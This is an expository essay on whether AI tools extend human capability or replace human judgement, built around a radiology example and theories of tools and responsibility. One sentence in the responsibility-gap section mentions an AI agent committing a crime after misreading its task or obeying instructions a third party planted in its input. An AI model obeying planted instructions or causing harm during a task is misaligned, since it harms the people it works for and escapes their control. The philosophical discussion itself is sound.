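# Tools that extend human capability and systems that replace human judgement

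## The distinction and where it came from

People use technology in their work for two different purposes. *Extension* is a use of technology that widens what a person can do while the act remains theirs. A cyclist covers more ground than a walker, for example, but still pedals, steers and picks the road. *Replacement* is a use of technology in which the system supplies the skill or makes the choice that used to come from the person. A passenger in a driverless taxi only names a destination, and the system picks the route and drives.

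"Automation" is the older and looser word for giving a task to a machine, and it can mean either extending a person's capability or replacing their judgement. An automatic gearbox changes gear but leaves the rest of the driving to the driver. Replacing a small part of a task can extend the capability of the person who does the rest, so the distinction depends a good deal on which part the machine takes.

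Writers on machinery have argued over this distinction since at least the industrial revolution. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it harder to draw, because people can set up much the same system either to extend a person's capability or to replace their judgement. A doctor reading a medical scan is a convenient test case.

### One scan, four arrangements

Suppose a hospital radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, must report on a chest CT scan that shows a small pale spot in the left lung. The radiologist has to notice the spot, work out what it probably is, and decide whether to advise leaving it alone, scanning again in three months, or taking a tissue sample with a needle. The hospital could use technology in this work in four ways.

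- **Arrangement A:** the radiologist gets a better screen, with zoom and contrast controls.
- **Arrangement B:** software marks regions of the image for the radiologist to look at.
- **Arrangement C:** software proposes a diagnosis, which the radiologist may accept, change or reject.
- **Arrangement D:** software issues the report.

When a better screen helps a doctor read a scan, the doctor still does the reading. The screen is a *tool*, which roughly means an artefact used by someone whose own intention, skill and control still explain the result. With the same screen, a first-year medical student would write a worse report, and the hospital's accountant could not write one at all.

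When the software marks regions of the scan, most people would still say that the doctor read it, though the answer now depends a little on the doctor. Suppose the software draws a box around the pale spot. If the radiologist examines the spot, judges it to be an old scar, and then checks the rest of both lungs as usual, the box has only helped. But a hurried radiologist might look only inside the boxes. The software then determines which parts of the scan the radiologist reads, and nobody examines a tumour outside the boxes.

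Arrangement C is the difficult one. Suppose the software proposes "probably malignant, recommend biopsy" to two radiologists. One studies the image before reading the proposal, reaches the same conclusion, and signs. The other reads the proposal, glances at the image, and signs. It seems right to say that the first doctor read the scan and the second approved a reading, but their reports are identical, and nothing in the patient's file records the difference.

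The proposal in arrangement C also combines a prediction with a judgement. The software predicts that the spot is probably malignant. Deciding whether to put a needle into the lung of a frail patient of eighty-four, given that prediction, takes *judgement*, which means deciding what to do where rules and predictions do not settle it, including how to weigh the possible outcomes. A radiologist might take the prediction from the software and make the judgement personally, or might accept both in one click.

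No doctor read the scan in arrangement D. The software can be said to have read it, in the sense that it turned an image into a finding. But if the finding is wrong, the patient will want somebody to answer for it, and software has no medical licence that could be revoked. The *performer* of an act is the person or organisation whose act it is, and who gets the credit and must answer for it. In arrangement D the candidates are the hospital, the company that made the software, and perhaps the doctor who ordered the scan and acted on the report. If the software also orders the biopsy, books the theatre and writes to the patient, it is an *AI agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, taking actions on its own. The performer, whoever that is, may then learn of the steps only afterwards.

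### From the spinning wheel to the computer

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx rejected two popular ways of distinguishing a tool from a machine. The first defined a machine as a complicated tool, which he thought useless for explaining history. The second held that a person powers a tool, while an animal, water or steam powers a machine. Marx pointed out that this would make an ox-drawn plough a machine, but a circular loom that weaves 96,000 picks (single passes of the thread) a minute a mere tool if one labourer turned it by hand.

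His own answer was based on what holds the working part. At a spinning wheel, the foot supplies the power and the hand spins by drawing and twisting the thread. The industrial revolution mechanised the hand's job first. Spinners who could manage two threads at once were very rare, while the first spinning jennies had twelve to eighteen spindles. The worker kept supplying the power, at least for a time, and gained a new job, "watching the machine with his eyes and correcting its mistakes with his hands", which is also a fair description of the radiologist in arrangement C.

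Marx held that the worker's skill passes over to the machine together with the tool. In a workshop the worker uses a tool, but "in the factory, the machine makes use of him". Some of his best evidence came from employers. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, told a commission on trade unions that his new machines needed only superintending, which any boy could do, and that he had cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750. Such testimony needs some discounting, because employers in dispute with their workers had every reason to call their skill trivial. Nasmyth had brought in the machines after long strikes. Marx also quotes manufacturers who said a factory hand's skill could be taught in six months, and they too were in a dispute at the time.

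Marx took two descriptions of the factory from Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the system. In one, workers skilfully tend a set of machines. In the other, the factory is a vast automaton and the workers are some of its organs. Marx thought the first could fit any large-scale use of machinery, and that the second fitted its use under capitalism. So the same equipment could extend people or absorb them, depending on who organised the work and for what end. That point does not depend on the rest of his economics, and it also applies to scan-reading software.

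Nearly a century later the question came up again among the people designing computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) borrowed the phrase "mechanically extended man" for older systems in which the operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, and the machinery extended first the arm and then the eye. He saw automation replacing such systems. The operators who remained in the new ones were there more to help the machines than to be helped by them, and they mostly did whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate. Licklider suggested that these systems might be called "humanly extended machines".

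Licklider wanted a third arrangement, a close partnership in which people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results while computers did the routine work in between. He based his argument partly on a small study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but the experience is familiar, and it gives a reason to expect that a machine could do most of the time-consuming work and leave the important part to the person.

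Licklider let the computer do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a "clearly secondary status". In arrangements C and D, the software's role in reading the scan is no longer secondary. This would not have surprised Licklider, who expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most things and offered his partnership as an interim stage that might last 10 years or 500. He also conceded that human and machine contributions would often be hard to separate, as when a computer suggests a course of action that agrees with the operator's own intuition. Similarly, a radiologist who studied the image first might not be able to say how much the software's proposal added.

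In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, was less interested in dividing the work than in making the person more capable. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), an edited version of the report, defines augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as they need to, and find solutions. Engelbart included solutions the person could never have found before, so extending capability in his sense means more than working faster.

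Engelbart's four means of augmentation were artefacts, language, method and training, and he insisted that they change together. He illustrated this with an imaginary typewriter that could copy any passage the user swept with a stylus. Rearranging old drafts would become easy, so a writer could put down thoughts in any order, sort them later, and take on more complex problems. A modest change in one low-level ability alters how the writer works at every level above it. The writer still needs what Engelbart called an "executive capability", the ability to use the right operations in the right order. In his example of writing a memo, that means planning, selecting and supervising. Much of the radiologist's expertise lies in this capability.

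Engelbart assumed that the whole system, the trained human together with the artefacts, language and method, performs a process. Taken literally, this makes the doctor one component of whatever reads the scan, in arrangement A as much as in arrangement C, which is awkward for anyone who wants to focus on the person's role. It was not a problem in his examples, because the purpose and the will were always human and the machine he imagined copied text without composing any.

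Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was dismayed when people hailed it as the beginning of automatic therapy. His *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) contrasted judgement with calculation and concluded that people should not give computers "tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Angus, 1979, *Wisdom and Machines*). His earlier *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) drew a different contrast, between machines that depend on sensors or human drivers and "autonomous" ones that run for long periods on an internal model of some part of the world. His simplest example of an autonomous machine was a clock. This contrast fits present systems poorly, since an AI agent has an elaborate internal model and also takes in new information at every step.

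Recent writing still discusses the two options, under newer names. Gerhard Fischer, in *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans*, a manuscript from about 2023, separates "AI versus Humans", which aims to replace people, from "AI and Humans", which aims to empower them. One of his examples of replacement is automatic line calling in tennis, where cameras track the ball, the system rules it in or out, and neither the players nor the referee can challenge the ruling. This is arrangement D, and it works well here, partly because ruling a ball in or out needs no weighing of outcomes. Fischer openly prefers empowerment, and his description of the other side is less fair as a result. He says its supporters rank technological advances above people, which few of them would accept. Like Licklider, he notes that replacement projects tend to use people as stopgaps for whatever the machine cannot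 yet do.

### The forms AI takes in late 2026

People who use AI at work in late 2026 mostly use it in one of four forms. A *suggestion* is a small piece offered while the person works, such as the next line of a program or a box around a spot on a scan. A *draft* is a complete product, such as a letter or a radiology report, that the person can edit before it goes out. A *recommendation* is a proposed choice, such as refusing a loan or biopsying the spot, that the person confirms or overrides. An *agent working alone* receives a goal, carries out the steps itself, and returns a result that somebody may or may not inspect.

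In the scan example, a suggestion corresponds to arrangement B, a draft or a recommendation to C, and an agent working alone to D. The match is loose, because the form determines only what the system delivers, not how people use it. A lawyer who rewrites a draft contract clause by clause has used it much as Engelbart's writer used old drafts, while a colleague who sends the same draft unread has let the system write the contract. An expert may review an agent's work line by line, or nobody may review it at all. Knowing which form a workplace has bought is therefore not enough to tell whether its staff are extending their own abilities or letting the system replace their judgement. To find that out, one has to ask three further questions.

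The first is who performed the act. In *Power Tools*, the essayist Michael Kowalski follows an imaginary musician named John through fifty years of electronic music. Around 1970 John writes a program that sounds like a jazz guitar, and a few years later he uses it to play a blues tune that he composed and owns. In 1978 he writes a program that generates a hundred blues tunes at a time, and it becomes unclear whose tunes they are. By 2020 his grandchildren set a couple of parameters and put the output on podcasts. Kowalski places the tipping point at the tune generator, where the program starts to make decisions. Until then John chose the notes. With the scan, the corresponding point comes somewhere between drawing a box around the spot and naming it.

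Marx and Engelbart hold opposite views of what happens to skill. Marx thought it passes from the worker to the machine, while Engelbart thought a better artefact requires more training and makes that training worthwhile. Each may be right about a different arrangement. A radiologist with a sharper screen still practises by reading scans all day, but one whose hospital has moved to arrangement D reads none.

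Finally, the arrangements differ in who can check the result. Licklider gave the human operator the rare cases for which the machine has no routine, and warned that many unlikely events, taken together, are often too likely to ignore. Handling them takes a person who knows the work. In arrangement C, a radiologist can catch a wrong proposal only if they can read the scan without it, and a hospital that has run arrangement D for ten years may not employ anyone who can.

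## What makes something a tool

A better screen is a tool for a radiologist, but software that issues the report on its own is not. Classifying the cases in between requires a more exact definition of a tool. Philosophers have written little about this, and most people who have offered definitions were working on another question, such as how to design decision aids or whether universities should welcome chatbots. Their definitions fit ordinary examples about equally well but differ on a few awkward ones. Six cases show the differences: a rake, a dishwasher, a calculator used by an adult, the same calculator used by a child who cannot add, a chess engine (a program that finds strong chess moves), and a language model (an AI system that writes text in reply to a request).

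### Tools as extensions of the body

The German philosopher Ernst Kapp argued in 1877 that people unconsciously copy their own organs into the things they make. A bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand becomes a bowl, and the arm and hand become a rake. Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, objected that fishing nets, books and telephones resemble no organ. Likening a net to webbed fingers proves little, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan had made a weaker claim, that every artefact does something the body already does, only faster or with more power. Brey's counterexample was electric lighting, because the body does not light its surroundings.

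Brey kept the word "extension" but dropped the idea that artefacts resemble the human faculties they extend. People begin with their bodily and mental faculties as the means of carrying out their intentions, and on his Extension Thesis every artefact adds to those means. A ladder, a long stick or a chainsaw, for example, lets someone get an apple that hangs ten feet up, out of reach. Brey thinks the thesis has no counterexamples, and he seems to be right, but a claim that holds for every artefact cannot help anyone tell a tool from a machine that does the job alone. It even holds for people. In one of Brey's examples, a landlord who cannot work out how much rice to plant hires an expert, who then serves as an extension of the landlord's mind. The expert is not an extension in the narrower sense, where the act remains the person's own, because the expert does the sum and the landlord does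 not.

Brey's finer distinctions come closer to what is needed. A car replaces the legs, which do nothing to move the traveller. A telescope enhances the eye by working together with it. A megaphone does the same for the voice, whereas a speech synthesiser needs no voice at all. Calculators are an odd case for Brey, because he thinks that neither the user nor the device performs the calculation. A unit made up of both performs it, and that unit needs a user who knows which operations to carry out and in what order. (This is less odd to philosophers who accept the extended mind thesis, on which thinking can take place partly outside the head.)

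It is also doubtful that tools amplify abilities. According to a passage quoted on Humanist, an academic discussion list, a device does not strengthen any of its user's abilities, but turns the task into a different problem that calls on different abilities. Using a calculator, for example, means pressing keys and reading a display, which is not a more powerful form of adding. So saying that a tool extends human capability is best understood as a claim about what a person can get done, not about the strength of their abilities.

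Martin Heidegger, the philosopher most often cited on this subject, asked how people experience the things they use, but he never defined a tool. *Is AI a tool or are you?*, by the pseudonymous academic hilariusbookbinder, explains his answer with two examples. A touch typist thinks about the words and forgets the keyboard, which Heidegger calls readiness-to-hand. Someone making a first cut with a new bandsaw pays close attention to the saw, which he calls presence-at-hand.

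Tools drop out of attention in skilled use, but this would make a poor definition, because a bandsaw is already a tool on the first day, when its user still has to think about it. A dishwasher also drops out of attention. A skilled typist forgets the keyboard while thinking about the sentence, whereas the owner of a dishwasher can stop thinking about the dishes altogether. Both things can happen with a language model. A writer may forget the software because they are absorbed in the argument or because they have stopped following it.

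### Whose act it is

The same essay offers its own condition, that a tool must increase personal agency, but only as a necessary one. Someone with a rake clears leaves faster and with less back strain than someone picking them up by hand, and the raking is still recognisably that person's action. A Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate contraption for a simple job such as stapling papers, looks like a tool but fails the condition because it makes the job harder. Morphine can meet the condition at first and later fail it. It frees a patient from pain after surgery, but if the patient becomes addicted, it takes away more freedom than it gave.

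Under this definition, a tool must increase what the person can do, and the act must stay theirs. The rake meets both requirements. A dishwasher easily meets the first, but it is hard to say whether it meets the second. Nobody objects when people press the button and say "I've done the dishes", but they would object if a pianist pressed a button on a player piano and said "I've played the sonata". The definition depends mostly on the word "recognisably", and hilariusbookbinder does not say what people are supposed to recognise.

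Jon Dron, who researches learning and technology at Athabasca University in Canada, supplies some of the missing detail. For Dron, in *Just a metatool?*, to call something a tool is shorthand for five conditions:

1. it is an object, in a very wide sense that includes digital and conceptual objects;
2. somebody uses it, or designed it, for a purpose;
3. it can extend the capabilities of an actor, who is typically human;
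4. the actor may perform an organised action, or a series of them, with it;
5. those actions change something other than the tool itself.

The fourth condition matters most for AI. A dish sponge is a tool, but a dishwasher is an appliance, because the maker's organisation of the work has entirely replaced the user's. Loading a dishwasher takes some skill, but it does its main job, the washing, without the user. Dron finds a vacuum cleaner harder to place. The motor sucks up dirt without help, which makes it an appliance, but a person steers the hose and chooses what to clean, and shops sell the attachments as "tools".

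Dron adds that a tool for one task is not automatically a tool for the tasks it makes possible. A computer is a tool for running programs, and a program may be a tool for repairing a corrupt disk, but that does not make the computer a tool for repairing disks. He also does not think a sheepdog is a tool. The shepherd's commands and treats are tools for directing the dog, and the dog does the herding.

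### Aids for people who know the work

Designers of early decision aids met the same problem in practice. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods compared two ideas of what a computer consultant should be, and criticised the one in which it solves problems that are beyond its user. In that design, the user starts a session, supplies the data the machine requests, and accepts or overrides the solution it offers. The designers meant to build an interface for the user, but the user ended up acting as the machine's interface with the world.

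Woods preferred to think of the machine consultant as a member of staff. The person stays in charge of the problem and uses the machine to find out what different actions would lead to, including side effects, and what they have overlooked. Woods drew partly on studies of people advising others about a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for some specific facts and then gave a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the visitor's. In the good sessions, adviser and visitor shared control and worked out together what the problem was. This is a reason to think the difference is not limited to machines, since an overbearing human expert can also take over a task.

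In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) divided tools by what the user has to know. Automation tools, such as dishwashers, cash machines and automatic gearboxes, work as closed systems with the expertise built in. Collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, chain saws and word processors, multiply the user's abilities, but only if the user has the relevant expertise. A layperson gets no benefit from a stethoscope and may be seriously injured using a chain saw.

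Autor, an economist, and Manyika, an executive at Google, argue that an automation tool has to work almost flawlessly, because nobody would put up with a lift that regularly stuck between floors. A collaboration tool can be useful even if it is quite fallible, because its user knows enough to make up for its mistakes. When a pilot lands in poor visibility, for example, an automatic landing system flies the aircraft, while a head-up display shows the plane's direction, pitch, power and airspeed in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot using the display is still flying, so there is no abrupt handover if it fails.

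Their test works less well on simple things. A rake takes almost no expertise to use, but it is very different from a dishwasher because the person does the raking. Expertise is a good guide only where the task is difficult. They also call both the automatic gearbox and the stethoscope tools, but if a tool's user has to supply the skill, the gearbox is not a tool.

### Enhancement, replacement and displacement

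*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to perform some part of human cognitive labour, a definition broad enough to include the abacus. Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, sorts these relationships into three types according to their effects on the people involved. The types can overlap, and the values in her table are typical rather than required.

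| Criterion | Replacement | Enhancement | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | neutral | beneficial | harmful |
| Effect on the person's cognition | unaffected | reskilling | deskilling |
| Hiding of human labour | minimal | possible | maximal |
| Equivalence to a human | worse or same | different | no |
| Other people in the loop | rare | possible | common |
| What the user puts in | transparent | transparent | opaque |
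| Desired output | specified | formal | unspecified |

Guest uses "replacement" narrowly, for a device that takes over some mental work and leaves the person's abilities as they were. Her example is the alarm clock, which took over from the knocker-upper, a person who went round waking dockers. In the broad sense, replacement means that the skill or the choice comes from the system. This covers the alarm clock and also nearly everything that Guest calls displacement, and it does not imply that the effect is neutral or harmful. Outside her framework, the word keeps the broad sense.

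Suppose a child knows the symbols for numbers and addition and can work a calculator, but cannot add. The calculator gives right answers, and the child avoids learning how to get them. If the numbers are too long for the display, the child is stuck, while an adult who can add could break the sum into parts or finish it on paper. Guest classes this case as mostly displacement. Her table gives "deskilling" as the typical effect, but a child who never learned to add has no skill to lose, so "never-skilling" would be a better word. An adult who already knows arithmetic saves time and loses almost nothing. Guest notes that their long division may fade, but that people tolerate this.

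She is less sure how to classify the adult's case, which she describes as likely enhancement in the text but lists as replacement in her table of examples. The line between the two types is evidently not sharp. The abacus is clearly an enhancement, since using it builds a new skill that also helps with mental arithmetic, and a person who has forgotten how to move the beads can't calculate with it. David Krakauer draws a similar line between complementary and competitive artefacts.

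Guest's value labels are harder to accept. Guest calls the alarm clock neutral, though it abolished the knocker-upper's trade. Guest calls the digital computer harmful, partly because it displaced the women who had worked as human "computers" and helped to write them out of history. Perhaps the second loss was worse, but in both cases the label depends on whether one considers the device's user or the worker it displaced.

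### Six cases

The table applies each definition to the six cases. The authors themselves judged the rake under the agency condition, the dishwasher under Dron and under Autor and Manyika, the language model under Dron, and the two calculator cases and the language model under Guest. The other entries follow from the authors' criteria and are open to some argument.

| Case | Brey | Agency condition | Dron | Autor and Manyika | Guest |
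|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rake | extension | met | tool | collaboration | no cognitive labour to speak of |
| Dishwasher | extension | doubtful | appliance | automation | little cognitive labour |
| Calculator, adult doing accounts | extension | met | tool for the accounts, appliance for the sums | both, for different tasks | enhancement or replacement |
| Calculator, child asked to add | extension | not met | appliance | automation | displacement |
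| Chess engine choosing a player's moves | extension | not met | appliance | automation | displacement |
| Language model writing a student's essay | extension | not met | "metatool" | automation | displacement |

Brey counts everything in the table as an extension. The other definitions mostly agree about the last three rows, where the person has handed over the thing they were supposed to do. They differ on the dishwasher, mainly because some depend on whether the user does the work and others on whether the user ends up better off, as a dishwasher's owner does.

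The chess engine row changes if the player uses the engine differently. Suppose the player works out a plan alone, loses the game, and then asks the engine what would have happened had the rook gone to the open file. This is what Woods wanted from a good adviser, and it meets the agency condition. In Autor and Manyika's terms, the engine has become a collaboration tool, although the program may be running the same search in both cases.

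A language model can go from replacing a skill to extending it in the same way, if a student writes the essay and asks the model to look for weaknesses. But Guest classes all use of language models for essay writing as displacement, without distinguishing a student who cannot write an essay from a scholar who has written fifty, although she makes that sort of distinction for the calculator. Her best reply would be that some of her criteria do not depend on the user. The system is opaque whoever prompts it, and hidden workers have always helped to refine its output. Both points are true and are reasons to object to how companies build these systems, but they do not show that every user loses a skill.

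### Is AI a tool?

Public debate about this question often assumes that one answer could cover all of AI. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), a piece for the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguishes three ways of framing AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and defends the last. On Margaryan's account, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on its own conduct. She argues that machines do not currently do this, so AI is an advanced tool and should stay firmly under human control.

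She was replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Harari repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2026. According to The Christian Post, he said that a person decides whether to use a knife on a salad or on another person, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself".

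Harari and Margaryan could both be right, because they mean different things by "agent". For Harari, an agent makes choices its user did not make, as a chess engine does. For Margaryan, an agent has purposes and self-reflection. Whether current systems lack everything on her list is open to dispute, but even if they do, they are not necessarily tools. A dishwasher has no forethought either, yet it does the washing instead of its user. Whether a thing has a mind is a separate question from whether its user did the work. Margaryan's demand for human control is also a claim about how people ought to use AI, and someone can agree with it while thinking that many people do not use AI that way.

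Dron's answer fits better between these positions. He thinks generative AI acts on its users' intentions and has none of its own, but works autonomously and uses tools such as programming languages and web crawlers. He counts the user's prompts as tools, like the shepherd's commands, and calls the model a "metatool", a thing that uses tools to do people's bidding. He worries that calling the model a tool flatters users into believing that it amplifies their thinking when they are really using its thinking instead. Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, also thinks that neural networks do not fit easily into the idea of an instrument, because they are partly autonomous, opaque and unpredictable.

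*Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (Sarkar, 2023) defends the word "tool" for a different reason, arguing that talk of "collaboration" with AI credits the machine for the work of the people who label its training data. With most software, the people who do the creative work are paid and credited, as are both the programmers who build Photoshop and the designers who use it. AI systems also depend on data labelers, including Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. Sarkar observes that nobody speaks of carpenter–hammer collaboration, and argues that what people call human-AI collaboration is really collaboration between humans who are far apart, which the term hides.

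Sarkar's point about credit is good and also applies to Autor and Manyika's "collaboration tools", though they mean little more by the phrase than that the user must take part. The point gives weaker support to the claim that AI is a tool. By Sarkar's own account, the usual arrangement of toolmaker and tool user does not fit AI, because it leaves out the people whose judgements the system replays. If a student hands in an essay that replays other people's skill, that is a reason to credit those people but hardly a reason to say that the student wrote the essay with a tool.

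Michael Sacasas, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, thinks both sides have overlooked what AI does to its users. His *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026) calls AI an environment. He argues that people can pick up a tool and put it down again, but an environment absorbs them and changes their perception and judgement over time, even if they use it carefully. He quotes Antón Barba-Kay, who points out that the word "tool" implies a limited set of uses, while AI has as many uses as language. Sacasas admits that his direct evidence is thin. One reader at a company with 600,000 employees told him that the most careful teams were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one, and a computer scientist told him something similar over lunch. Sacasas also overstates his case, since plenty of people do open a language model, ask one question and close it, though AI is much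 harder to put down when an employer has built the whole day's work around it.

### A relation between user, task and artefact

The evidence from the cases favours treating "tool" as the name of a relation between an object, its user and a task, rather than a kind of object. The adult and the child press the same keys on the same calculator and read the same correct total, but they have different abilities and different tasks. If they exchanged places, the sums would come out the same, but the child could not do the accounts. The task matters even when the user is the same. An accountant using a calculator is working normally at the office but cheating in a mental arithmetic contest. Dron gives the example of a pebble, which is a tool for someone sharpening a knife but not for someone mixing it into concrete. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins likewise argues that devices that help people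 think are useful only together with the knowledge of how to use them.

An artefact's design determines which relations a person can have with it, and sometimes allows only one. A dishwasher cannot be a tool for washing a plate, whatever its owner's attitude. If a diagnostic program prints only a verdict, a doctor can accept or reject it but cannot ask the program anything. These cases count against the popular view that everything depends on how people use a technology. The relational account can answer the objection that it lets the maker off too lightly, because the artefact is one of the relation's three terms. Autor and Manyika are about right that AI will automate or collaborate depending on how people design it and how someone chooses to use it.

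A more troublesome objection is that anything counts as a tool if its task is described broadly enough. A dishwasher is a tool for running a household. Software that reads every scan without a doctor is a tool for running a hospital, and the manager who bought it may well be using it with skill and control. The best response is to accept this and insist that people name the user and the task. The software is then a tool for the manager, whose task is to get reports out on time, but not for the radiologist, whose task was to read the scans. Without a user and a task, the claim that "AI is just a tool" is too incomplete to be true or false.

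Whether something counts as a tool depends on what the person's task is taken to be. What other people rely on the person for usually settles this, although sellers will define the task to suit themselves. A teacher who asks a child to add wants the child to do the addition, so producing a total some other way doesn't complete the task. A patient who has been promised a radiologist's opinion is relying on the radiologist to form one, not merely to operate some software.

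Sacasas's worry concerns the user. A device may stop being a tool because its user has changed, even if the device has not. The patient's morphine is chemically the same drug before and after the addiction. Someone who has drafted contracts for twenty years and now asks a language model for a first version may be using a tool, because they still rely on their own skill to decide what goes out. After several more years of approving first versions, they may no longer be using that skill, even if the software and the finished contracts look the same.

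## Who performed the act

If clients cannot tell whether their lawyer used software as a tool or only approved what it wrote, it is reasonable to ask why the difference matters. A common answer is that it settles who performed the act, and therefore who deserves the praise, the blame or the lawsuit. The argument has five steps:

1. When a person uses a tool, their own intention, skill and control explain the result.
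2. Credit, blame and the duty to answer for a result belong to whoever's intention, skill and control explain it.
3. When a system supplies the skill and picks among the options, the person only asks and approves.
4. The person's contribution then no longer explains the result, and it becomes unclear who performed the act.
5. People need to know who performed an act that affects them. Whoever puts such a system to work should therefore keep the performer identifiable or name one in advance.

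The weakest step is the assumption that credit, blame and the duty to answer for an act all go to the same person. They often don't, even when no machine is involved.

### What the user puts in

Even with simple tools, the user's intention never fully explains the result. Potters, for example, leave part of a glaze's pattern to the kiln. Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?*, argues that a practised user of AI can likewise remain the only agent involved. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. The robot paints single lines well but whole pictures badly, so the painter learns to give finer, step-by-step commands and eventually knows what to expect from each. When gallery visitors complain that a robot made the picture, Holtgrave sides with the painter. He thinks that if they knew the robot as well as the painter does, they would attribute any flaw in the picture to how the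 painter used the robot. On his account, people mostly see a machine as an agent when they do not know how to use it.

The example shows that a user's contribution need not shrink when the machine makes every stroke. Holtgrave also accepts that a one-line prompt contributes about as much to a song as one brush stroke does to a painting. But knowing what a device will produce is not enough to make the product one's own. A regular at a restaurant may know exactly how the kitchen will cook the fish, and order it precisely, without having cooked anything. The painter has a better claim than the diner because the painter's commands determine how the picture looks, line by line. A user's claim to the result depends on whether their skill went into the features that people value.

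A person who only asks and approves can still contribute to the act, and how much they contribute depends on what they would have rejected. A newspaper editor who turns down nine headlines and accepts the tenth has used skill, provided they could say what was wrong with the nine. A radiologist who accepts every diagnosis the software proposes has used almost no skill.

### Acting through other people

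People relied on the skill of others long before computers. hilariusbookbinder quotes Aristotle, who called a ship's rudder the helmsman's lifeless tool and the look-out man a living one. Ministers give speeches written by ghostwriters, and companies build bridges through their workers. Nobody concludes that these acts have no performer. If acting through someone else's skill is so ordinary, it is not obvious why acting through a machine's skill should be a problem.

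The argument goes wrong because the person who must answer for an act is not always the person who gets credit for it. If a minister's ghostwritten speech insults an ally, the minister's office carries the duty to answer for it, and "my speechwriter chose the word" is no defence. If the speech contains a beautiful sentence, anyone who knows about the ghostwriter will credit the ghostwriter's skill. Both can be blamed for the insult, the ghostwriter for writing it and the minister for not reading the draft.

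Someone can have a duty to answer for an act without having supplied any of the skill behind it. In many countries, the law makes employers pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, however carefully the employers chose and trained them. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, lists a proposal by the philosopher Trystan Goetze that people take vicarious responsibility for AI in a similar way, because they are morally entangled with what it does.

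But software still differs from staff. The minister can question, promote or sack the ghostwriter, and the ghostwriter can refuse to write the insult. When a hospital hands its scans to software, it can still answer for the reports, but no doctor has the skill that produced them or could have objected. Some of what used to belong to a person now seems to belong to nobody. Philosophers call this a gap, and they have described one for blame and another for credit.

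### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap*, by Andreas Matthias, gave the gap in blame its name in 2004. It argued that the usual rules for assigning responsibility do not fit machines that learn. People are responsible only for what they control, Matthias held, which means that they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have real alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because the maker cannot predict what it will learn and the user has no manual that describes it.

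One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its programmers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. When a healthy patient suffers the worry and expense of a false alarm, Matthias can find nobody to blame, because the programmers made the right trade-off. An expert could check each result and take responsibility for it, but the clinic uses the software because it has no expert. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

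Matthias was right that nobody could have foreseen that particular false alarm, but the programmers can still be responsible for it. They knew that some healthy patients would get bad news, and they chose to allow it. Dog owners likewise answer for letting a dog run loose, even though they cannot predict whom it will bite. Matthias partly conceded the point in his footnotes, where he allowed that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for failing to advertise its dangers. He also described how societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, such as a remote-controlled Mars vehicle falling into a hole during a sandstorm. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) later proposed criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility that would avoid the question of whether machines have minds.

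*The Accountability Horizon* credits Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci with distinguishing four gaps in responsibility. In a culpability gap, the one Matthias described, nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability arises when nobody can explain a decision to the people it affects, and one in public accountability arises when officials cannot explain it to citizens. A gap in active responsibility arises when the people who build and use a system do not see preventing harm as their job. The dog owner's case is a good reply on culpability, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know why the software flagged a particular slide.

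AI agents make that reply harder to give. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to an agent that commits a crime. The law cannot hold the agent responsible, because the agent has no legal personhood. Neither the developer nor the user who wrote the prompt could predict the crime. The agent may have misread its task or followed instructions that a third party planted in its input. If several agents worked together, perhaps no single step explains the outcome. The programmers of the cancer software knew what sort of mistake to expect. Someone who asks a general-purpose agent to arrange a holiday may not, but they do know that agents go wrong, and they can be careless about how much they let one do.

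### The achievement gap

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm described the matching gap in credit. On their account, how great an achievement is depends on the value of the outcome, how far the person's own contribution rather than luck brought it about, how much effort or training it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. A lottery winner has to buy a ticket but wins by luck. A radiologist who approves whatever the software proposes is a little like the lottery winner, because the proposals are nearly always right but the radiologist contributes little to them.

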